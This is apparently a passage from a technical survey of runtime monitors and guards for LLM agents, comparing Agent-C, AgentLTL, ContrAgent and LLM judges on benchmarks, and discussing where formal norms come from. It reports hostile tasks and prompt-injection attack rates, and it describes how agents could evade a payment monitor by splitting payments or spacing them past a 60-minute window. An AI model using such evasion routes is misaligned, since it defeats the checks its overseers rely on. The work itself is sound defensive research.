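In AgentDojo, the median early alarm came one call before the harmful one. Some of these alarms may again have been reactions to the user's own task. An alarm at the harmful call is early enough if a guard holds the call until the monitor has checked it, but too late if the monitor reads a log afterwards.

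Replay also cannot show what an agent would do after a guard blocked its call. The agent might ask for approval, give up, or look for another tool with the same effect.

### A record with twelve fields

To make rules about approvals, time and origin testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event contain twelve fields:

| What the fields cover | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who acted and when | Time stamp, actor, session |
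| The act | Tool, type of action, object, recipient |
| The basis for it | Approval number, source of the data, trust domain |
| Its effect | State before, state after |

Existing attack collections provide the tool and the type of action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. The researchers argue that the other fields would be easy to add because the program that runs the tools has this information when the call is made. They also stress that an approval field stays empty if the user is never asked for approval.

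The bill-paying company would need to record a little more than the list includes. N1 requires an amount, but the list has no separate field for one. The list also has only one time stamp, so a monitor could not tell from the record whether an approval arrived 80 minutes late.

### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks each tool call before it runs. A developer writes the rules, using terms such as "before" and "after". One rule for a shop allows the agent to open an order only after it has identified the user by email, and only if that user owns the order. A rule can also query the shop's database, for instance to check that a refund goes to the original payment method.

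When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It adds the proposed call to the record of the run so far.
2. It translates the record and the rules into logical formulas.
3. It asks a solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy formulas, whether any continuation of the run could still comply with the rules.
4. If one exists, the tool runs. If the solver finds none or runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again.

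If Agent-C can access a model's internal probabilities, it can go back to an earlier point in the unfinished call and have the model continue differently. If the model is a commercial one behind a web service, Agent-C has to request the whole call again. In a test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, going back used up to 54% fewer output tokens (word fragments) and raised the share of completed tasks by a few percentage points.

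The researchers used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, and wrote 17 more for each domain in which the user tries to make the agent break the rules. The table shows the retail results. "Completed" counts only tasks that the agent finished without breaking a rule, and "harm" is the share of the 17 hostile tasks in which the user got the forbidden result. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether the agent follows a written policy.

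| Agent and guard | Conformed, ordinary tasks | Completed, ordinary tasks | Harm, hostile tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5, no guard | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
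| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |

The weaker model gained the most, with Agent-C doubling the share of tasks the model completed. One exception to the pattern is the airline test with Qwen3-32B, where the agent completed slightly more tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). The hostile tests are small, and the 29.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 5 of 17 tasks.

Tasks took longer with a guard. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a guard. Some of the extra time may come from agents continuing tasks they would otherwise have abandoned.

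### AgentLTL: warning an agent or stopping it

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use the same formal rules to score finished runs and to check calls in advance. Each rule has a weight, and the score is:

```
compliance = 1 - (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)
```

During a run, AgentLTL blocks a call only if the call definitely violates a rule. It has to wait until the run ends to check requirements that something eventually happen, as expected from the theory of finite traces.

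The experiments compared two ways for AgentLTL to intervene. With warnings, AgentLTL blocks a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but allows the call if the agent repeats it. With forced stops, AgentLTL ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Seven models worked through 12 types of procedure using artificial arithmetic tools, with 360 runs for each model and setting. The table shows average compliance scores.

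| Model | No intervention | Warnings | Forced stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings raised the score for five of the seven models, even though agents could ignore them. Agents rarely persisted with a blocked call, which suggests that many violations were mistakes the model could correct once warned. The main drawback was longer runs. Forced stops lowered the score for three models, because a stopped agent can't correct earlier mistakes or finish the remaining steps.

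Without intervention, the models usually chose the right tools, and the rules they broke were mostly about the order of calls. They could also reach a correct answer without following the correct procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but had a compliance score of only 0.735.

Elkoussy and Perez warn that blocking can itself do harm. If a guard stops an agent between two steps of a transaction, money may have left one account without reaching another. Their experiment does not measure this risk because its arithmetic tools have no such side effects.

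### ContrAgent: contracts between an agent and its environment

The rules in ContrAgent are contracts with two parts. The assumption states what the environment must provide, such as correct information about refund limits. The guarantee states what the agent must then do, such as keeping refunds within the limit. If the assumption fails permanently, the contract no longer counts against the agent. A report can therefore distinguish an agent that ignored the limit from one that received a wrong limit.

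After every event, ContrAgent rewrites each contract into what remains to be checked, much as Bauer and Falcone's monitors do, so the time per event does not grow with the length of the run. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it sends the agent a message naming the contract the call would break and, where possible, what to do first. At the end of a session, it reminds the agent of unfulfilled duties.

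Xiao and colleagues ran a live test on SOPBench, which contains customer service tasks with written procedures in seven fields. They used gemini-2.5-flash on 40 tasks per field. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it left undone.

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
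| Procedure in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker version of the model, putting the procedure in the instructions achieved 45% safety, while ContrAgent stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%, because blocking bad calls doesn't make a weak agent better at its task.

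The researchers also replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models through the same contracts, which flagged only about 75% of the unsafe runs. For gemini-2.5-flash, the model in the live test, the contracts flagged 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. The researchers attribute the gap to violations that no contract covers.

In a replay of AgentDojo across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of the harmless tasks. It took 0.16 milliseconds per call for GPT-4o. These results look far better than those of the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues, but ContrAgent's contracts contained more information, including the legitimate recipients for each task, which came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company rarely knows in advance whom an agent should write to. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no harmful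 tool call, for example because the agent only gave the user a false answer.

The two studies differ even more on R-Judge. ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Its contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risks, so the result may partly reflect a close fit to R-Judge. Another reason to want an independent test is that two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

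### What 100% conformance covers

Agent-C's perfect score follows largely from how it works. Kamath and colleagues prove that a run that complies with the written rules will still comply after any call that Agent-C lets through, and the experiment measures compliance with policies the researchers had written as rules. The result is valuable because the proof holds for any model, however badly it behaves. But it doesn't show that the agent does what the company meant the rules to require, which is what the company cares about.

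If the company writes the first sentence of N1 as a rule for Agent-C but forgets the second, which adds small payments together, an agent that makes two payments of 300 to p9 conforms fully to the rule but still violates N1. Even with both sentences, Agent-C would miss a payment split between a1 and a2 unless the company combined their records.

The evidence behind a rule can also be weak. In the τ-bench tests, some actions require the user's confirmation, which the agent records by calling the tool action_confirmed. The rule checks only that the agent reported a confirmation, so an agent that misread "I'm not sure" as a yes would still satisfy it. The company could avoid this by recording the user's own click instead.

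Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the database while it checks a call. That assumption is doubtful when two agents pay from one account. The proof covers only runs that end properly. If the agent stops while a required call is outstanding, Agent-C can mark the run as ended in error, but it cannot make the agent finish.

A conformance rate means little without the share of tasks completed, because an agent that refused every request would conform to most rules. Qwen3-8B with Agent-C conformed in 100% of the retail tasks and completed 42.1% of them.

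Low conformance can be just as misleading. Xiao and colleagues checked 37 policy rules on recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In 97–99% of the runs in which Claude 3.7 reached the right result, it broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. In the retail tasks, the rate at which it completed a task four times out of four without any violation was 0% with this rule and 59% without it. A company that saw only the 0% figure might have replaced a fairly reliable agent because of a formality.

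### A second model as judge

A company could instead have a second language model read each tool call and decide whether it complies with the written policy. No one would need to translate the policy into formal rules, and that model could consider what a message means.

The 2026 SOPBench test directly compared the two approaches. The judge and ContrAgent both scored 98% on safety, but the judge blocked so many legitimate calls that the agent completed only 24% of the permitted tasks. The agent's completion rate under the judge fell as procedures got longer, from 68% with one or two conditions to 6% with ten or more. ContrAgent's success rate was at least 77% at every length.

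Repeated checking may explain part of this. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking each call, an agent that needs ten calls avoids a wrong block only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A judge that seems accurate on single calls can therefore still make an agent nearly useless.

In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, agents also completed fewer tasks with DynaGuard than with Agent-C, and DynaGuard missed violations, such as an agent cancelling another person's reservation. DynaGuard has only 8 billion parameters, and a larger judge might do better. But all these comparisons come from researchers presenting a rival method, who had less reason to look for the best possible judge.

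Judges do better at evaluating finished runs for harmful content. On R-Judge, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 74.4%, compared with 91.8% for ContrAgent. But Xiao and colleagues report that AgentAuditor, a judge that can look up earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. The unsafe records that ContrAgent missed were harmful in meaning rather than procedure.

Agreement between rules and judges can be low even on a seemingly simple question. Elkoussy and Perez had agents answer questions about program code and checked whether every name and number in an answer had appeared in a tool result. Their formal rule accepted 20.9% of the answers, while a judge that read the whole run accepted 6.4%. The rule accepts any answer without names or numbers, including a refusal, and it cannot detect a false sentence that contains a correct name. The judge may have caught such cases, but without a human check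 of the disagreements, it is unclear which was right more often.

The two methods also work well together. The gateway of Chen and colleagues, which sends a model only the actions that its rules don't settle, interfered with far fewer safe actions than the model did alone. The bill-paying company could similarly use formal rules to check whether a payment has an approval, and a judge to read a1's messages to suppliers. Since the judge will sometimes be wrong about whether a message is misleading, a person should read any message it flags before the company takes action against the agent.

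## Where patterns and formal norms come from

Agent-C can guarantee that a run complies with formal rules, but someone has to write those rules first. A monitor checks the formal rule, which may differ from the norm people intended.

Suppose a1 pays 300 to p9 at minute 100 but uses an old account number. The bank returns the money at minute 110, and a1 pays 300 to the right account at minute 130. The running total for p9 reaches 600, so the monitor reports an unapproved large payment, although the company has spent only 300. N1 does not mention refunds, so whoever formalises it has to decide whether to subtract them from the total.

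Subtracting refunds from the total, which seems the obvious repair, allows a late refund record to overturn a finding that small payments had reached 500. No late record could do this while all amounts were positive. The refund must also come from the bank's records, because an agent that could enter refunds itself could reset its own total.

The 60-minute limit in N1 is also arbitrary. An agent that pays p9 499 every 61 minutes never makes two payments within 60 minutes, so it can pay out 24 × 499 = 11,976 in a day without approval. A 24-hour limit would catch this, but it would also add up unrelated bills from a supplier that delivers several times a day. If an engineer chose 60 minutes because the engine's window happened to be that long, the company is enforcing a limit that nobody with authority over spending chose.

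Kamath and colleagues print two policies from an online shop together with formal versions for Agent-C, and both pairs differ slightly:

| Policy | Formal version | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| First confirm the user's identity by email, or by name and zip code | Before opening an order, the agent must have found the user by email | Blocks a customer who gave a name and zip code |
| Refund to the original payment method or an existing gift card | The method matches the original, or its identifier contains "gift_card" | Does not test whether the card exists or whose it is |

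The researchers call the second translation faithful. The differences may be harmless if another rule covers names and the refund tool checks the card, but someone reading only the policy would not know these checks were needed.

### Terms without a threshold

Some norms don't contain a number. In *Prompting LLMs for the Run-Time Event Calculus*, Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2025) give an example from public transport, where a bus is driven unsafely if it makes sharp turns or accelerates or brakes abruptly. They note that recognising abrupt acceleration may require knowing the type of bus. Similarly, if N2 required agents to file receipts "promptly", that might mean within an hour for a taxi fare and within a week for a building contract.

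The company can fix a threshold, as the actual N2 does with its 120 minutes. Agents then know what the norm requires, and the monitor can reach a verdict by itself. But any single number will be wrong in some cases, for instance when the receipt system is down for three hours.

The monitor could instead ask a person to judge whether each receipt was prompt, which allows for circumstances but is slow and expensive. If everyone agrees that two hours is prompt and three days is not, the monitor can decide the clear cases and send the rest to a reviewer. When agents make 1,000 payments a month and 9% of the receipts fall in between, the reviewer has 90 cases to judge, which takes seven and a half hours at five minutes each. The reviewer's decisions may later suggest a better threshold.

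If neither is practical, the company can leave the norm unmonitored. This is acceptable for a norm such as "negotiate reasonably", but the monitor's report should list it as unmonitored. Otherwise a manager may mistake the absence of alarms for compliance.

### Rules written by experts

Experts have traditionally written the definitions by hand. *Composite Event Recognition for Maritime Monitoring* (2019) describes RTEC patterns for activities at sea, such as one ship towing another. The researchers built these patterns with domain experts to make recognition more accurate. They tested the patterns on large real datasets and published every activity that the system recognised around Brest.

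One of the simplest maritime definitions shows what an expert contributes. Kouvaras and colleagues use three rules for a ship being inside an area such as a restricted fishing ground:

- The state starts when the ship enters the area.
- It ends when the ship leaves.
- It also ends when the ship stops transmitting its position.

Someone who knows logic but not shipping might omit the third rule, which keeps inertia from prolonging the state after the signals stop. The rule prevents false alarms about ships that have left, but a ship can escape detection by entering a protected area and switching off its transmitter. The monitor therefore needs another pattern for ships that go silent there.

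Hand-written rule sets are moderate in size. The one for the committee vote has 15 rules with 29 conditions, and the one for maritime monitoring has 32 rules with 105 conditions. They are difficult to write because few people know both the domain and the rule language. In *Towards Federated LLM-Powered CEP Rule Generation and Refinement*, Lotfian Delouee, Pernes and colleagues describe the usual ways of obtaining patterns, from experts or from historical data, as time-consuming and prone to human error.

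### Rules learned from labelled streams

If people can recognise an activity but not define it, a program can try to learn the definition from examples. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that, together with background knowledge, reproduce the labels. Suppose the company has records of when agents were suspended, but nobody wrote down the reason. They show a1 suspended from minute 221 and a2 from minute 251. A learner for Event Calculus rules could proceed like this:

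1. Find the moments of change. a1 was not suspended at minute 220 but was at 221, so by inertia something must have started the suspension at 220.
2. Collect every fact about that moment that rules may mention. a1's receipt became overdue, the payee was p9, the amount was 300, and it was a Tuesday.
3. Replace a1 with a variable, which gives a very specific rule that can apply to any agent.
4. Drop conditions, and keep the shortest set of rules that starts a suspension at the recorded moments and at no others.
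5. When new records contradict the rules, add a condition to a rule that fires too often, or add a rule for a suspension that none of the others explains.

The learner will probably produce the rule that an agent is suspended when its receipt becomes overdue. But both examples involve p9, so a rule limited to overdue receipts for p9 fits them equally well, and the learner selects the general rule only because it is shorter. More records will distinguish the two rules only if they include an overdue receipt for another payee.

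*Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming* (2014) compares two systems, ILED and XHAIL, that learn definitions of activities such as fighting from data that include the CAVIAR surveillance videos. *Distributed Online Learning of Event Definitions* (2017) also uses CAVIAR to learn the conditions that start and end an activity.

The CAVIAR labels contain errors, mostly annotation mistakes. A learner required to reproduce every label would need extra rules to account for them. The ILED experiments also used synthetic data generated from the hand-written CAVIAR definitions. A perfect score on such data would show that the learner can recover rules experts wrote, but not that those rules are right.

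In the synthetic data, any moment without a label counts as a negative example of the activity. This is reasonable when a program generates the labels. It would be risky if staff labelled norm violations, because any violation they missed would become a training example of compliant behaviour.

Labels are also scarce because the activities of interest are rare, as Kouvaras and colleagues point out. If 0.1% of agent-days contain a violation, as in the earlier example, staff would have to label about 100,000 agent-days to collect 100 violations.

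### Rules translated by a language model

A language model can write the rules without labelled examples. Kouvaras and colleagues tested this in 2026 with genRTEC. Its prompts first explain RTEC's predicates and give example rules. For each application, they then list the available events and describe one concept at a time in plain English, and the model translates each description into rules. Later concepts can build on earlier ones. If a description mentions a concept that comes later, the prompt has to include a warning, because the model otherwise tends to produce inconsistent rules.

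The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on seven applications, five times each, and used two measures to compare the generated rules with hand-written ones. The F1 score compares the intervals that RTEC computes from the two sets of rules. Syntactic similarity, which is meant to estimate how much correction the generated rules need, compares the rules themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. It pairs up rules, and the conditions within them, to get the best match, then averages how similar they are.

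For each of the six applications with data, at least one model achieved a perfect or almost perfect F1 score. Claude's score was perfect for the committee vote, NetBill, city transport and surveillance video, and almost perfect for ships. GPT-5's was perfect for the formal debate. The seventh application, clinical guidelines, had no data to run the rules on, but the generated rules were almost identical to the hand-written ones.

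When the models did make mistakes, the consequences varied:

| Mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Or" became "and" | In a debate, a concession should take effect if it is not objectionable or if nobody objects, but the rule required both | Concessions took effect too rarely |
| Missing rule | Nothing reset members' votes for a new round | Old votes could affect the next result |
| Extra argument | A consumer's duty to send a payment order also named the merchant | Same intervals, but a much lower F1 score and slower reasoning |
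| Superfluous rules | Separate rules ended each stage of a vote, although the next stage ends it anyway | Almost none |

Neither measure reliably reflects how harmful a mistake is. The extra argument lowered the F1 score only because the names no longer matched, and unnecessary rules reduce similarity without changing any verdict. The first mistake would matter most to the bill-paying company, because if N1 accepted approval from either the manager or the finance office and the generated rule required both, nearly every large payment would cause a false alarm.

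These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on an ordinary company policy. The hand-written rules for five of the seven applications are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers wrote the rules for the other two, the debate and the clinical guidelines, and kept them private, so memorisation can't explain all of the results. But the descriptions were also unusually precise, with numbered alternatives and explicit conditions for when a state starts and ends, so whoever wrote them had already done much of the formalising. A company would also have no hand-written rules for comparison, so it would not know which model's output to trust.

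Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can also translate plain language into Agent-C's rules, which makes the system easier to adopt. However, a guard will enforce the generated rule exactly as written, including any translation mistakes, such as an "and" that should have been an "or".

### Norms inferred from behaviour

Sometimes there is no text to translate. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, consider an agent that joins a group and has to work out its norms by watching the others. The agent knows the plans that the others can choose from, and goes through these steps:

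1. It infers from a sequence of actions which plan another agent is carrying out.
2. It keeps as possible obligations the steps and states that occur whenever agents carry out a given task.
3. It generates other plans for the same goal, and lists as possible prohibitions the steps and states that the observed agent avoided.
4. It removes from the prohibitions anything that it has seen an agent do in the course of that task.

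In their travel example, a norm forbids passing through London. If a planner finds routes through London but no traveller ever takes one, the newcomer concludes that such routes may be forbidden.

Suppose a new agent, a3, watches a1 and a2 pay large bills. They always open the invoice, request approval and pay by bank transfer, never by cheque. The method would suggest that opening the invoice and requesting approval are both obligatory and that cheques are forbidden. But only the approval requirement is a company norm. Agents a1 and a2 open the invoice to get the account number, and they avoid cheques because cheques are slower.

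The basic method also assumes that nobody violates a norm. If a3 sees a single payment without approval, it stops treating approval as obligatory. Oren and Meneguzzi describe an extension that can handle violations. In other work, agents learn norms from the sanctions they see, but this requires violations to be fairly common and sanctions to be visible.

Observing what agents usually do cannot establish what they are permitted to do. If a1 and a2 run on the same language model, they may share a habit of splitting payments, and a3 would see splitting as normal. Each unapproved payment violates N1, however common such payments are. The company's response might change that. If managers have known about the practice for years and never objected, agents could reasonably claim that it was permitted, but the evidence for this is the managers' conduct, not the frequency of the payments. A company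 can still turn inferred norms into questions for a manager, such as "Are agents allowed to pay by cheque?"

### Testing a definition

A definition needs testing before anyone acts on its verdicts, whatever its source. A good start is to invent short traces with known verdicts, particularly at the boundaries, such as totals of 499 and 500, payments 60 and 61 minutes apart, or a refund between two payments. The company can check these traces by deliberately changing an "or" to an "and" in the rule. If every trace still gets the expected verdict, the traces would not have caught that mistake in a generated rule either.

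Replaying past records shows how a definition behaves on real work, and it can help to choose a threshold. Suppose the company replays last year's payments with three different limits for adding small payments together, and a reviewer judges which of the reported cases should have had approval:

| Limit | Cases reported | Should have had approval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 12 | 9 |
| 8 hours | 40 | 21 |
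| 24 hours | 210 | 24 |

Moving from 60 minutes to 8 hours adds 28 reports and 12 real cases, which may be worth the reviewer's time, but extending to 24 hours adds another 170 reports and only three more real cases. The replay can't show how agents would adapt, since an agent trying to avoid approval could start waiting eight hours.

Replay is worse at finding violations that the definition misses, because somebody has to search the runs that raised no alarm. If a reviewer checks 300 random agent-days from these runs and finds no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (with 95% confidence), ten times the rate in the earlier example.

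Verdicts from replayed runs should also match those of the live monitor. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues use the same compiled checker for replay and live monitoring. They prove that, if a contract's assumption holds and its guarantee is a safety property, a finished run counts as a violation exactly when the live checker would have found one during the run.

Before the contracts are used, ContrAgent also checks that some agent could satisfy each contract and that some environment could satisfy its assumption, and it looks for conflicts between contracts. A contract with an impossible guarantee still passes the first check if its assumption can fail, because any agent satisfies the contract when the assumption fails.

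### When experts disagree

Reviewers may disagree about which runs are violations even when they agree on most runs. Suppose two people judge the same 100 runs, each reports 10 violations, and their verdicts match on 90 runs. They agree on only five of the 15 runs that at least one of them reported. No monitor can match both people, and a monitor's measured accuracy depends on whose labels the company uses.

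*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar problem when lawyers, ethicists and others write rules for a robot together. They bring different jargon, goals and priorities, and their rules can conflict or repeat each other. For example, one robot in the paper can open the curtains and recognise that a user is undressed. If an undressed user asks it to open the curtains, a rule to do what the user asks conflicts with a rule to protect the user's privacy. The rules are in SLEEC, a formal language close enough to English for people without technical training to use.

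More records may resolve a disagreement about what happened, but someone with authority over the norm has to settle a disagreement about what it means. The company should then add the disputed case and the decision to its test traces.

### Changing a norm while the monitor runs

Such decisions lead to new versions of a norm, often while agents are in the middle of a task. Suppose that at minute 160 the company shortens the deadline for receipts from 120 to 60 minutes. If the engine replaces the old rule and recomputes a window that still includes minute 40, it will report a1's receipt for p7 as 50 minutes late. a1 filed that receipt after 110 minutes, when the limit was still 120, so the engine has applied the new norm retroactively even though nobody decided it should.

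To avoid this, the company can make the deadline itself a fluent, and have each payment keep the deadline in force when the agent made it:

```
initiatedAt(receipt_state(Ag,P)=due(D), T) <-
    happensAt(pay(Ag,P,Amount), T),
    holdsAt(deadline=D, T)
fi(receipt_state(Ag,P)=due(120), receipt_state(Ag,P)=overdue, 120)
fi(receipt_state(Ag,P)=due(60),  receipt_state(Ag,P)=overdue, 60)
```

The receipts for p9 are still due at minutes 220 and 250 under these rules, and only payments after minute 160 have the shorter deadline. The engine has to keep the old version as long as records from before the change can still arrive. Because records can be delayed by up to 90 minutes, it needs the old version until minute 250 for new payment records, and longer for duties that are already running.

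Agents also need to learn of the change. Oren and Meneguzzi observe that many systems assume a fixed set of norms that every new agent knows immediately. The company can instead send each agent a notice and record its receipt as an event. If the new norm takes effect for each agent only when its notice arrives, the monitor can apply the old deadline to a bill that a2 pays at minute 165, before receiving the notice at minute 170.
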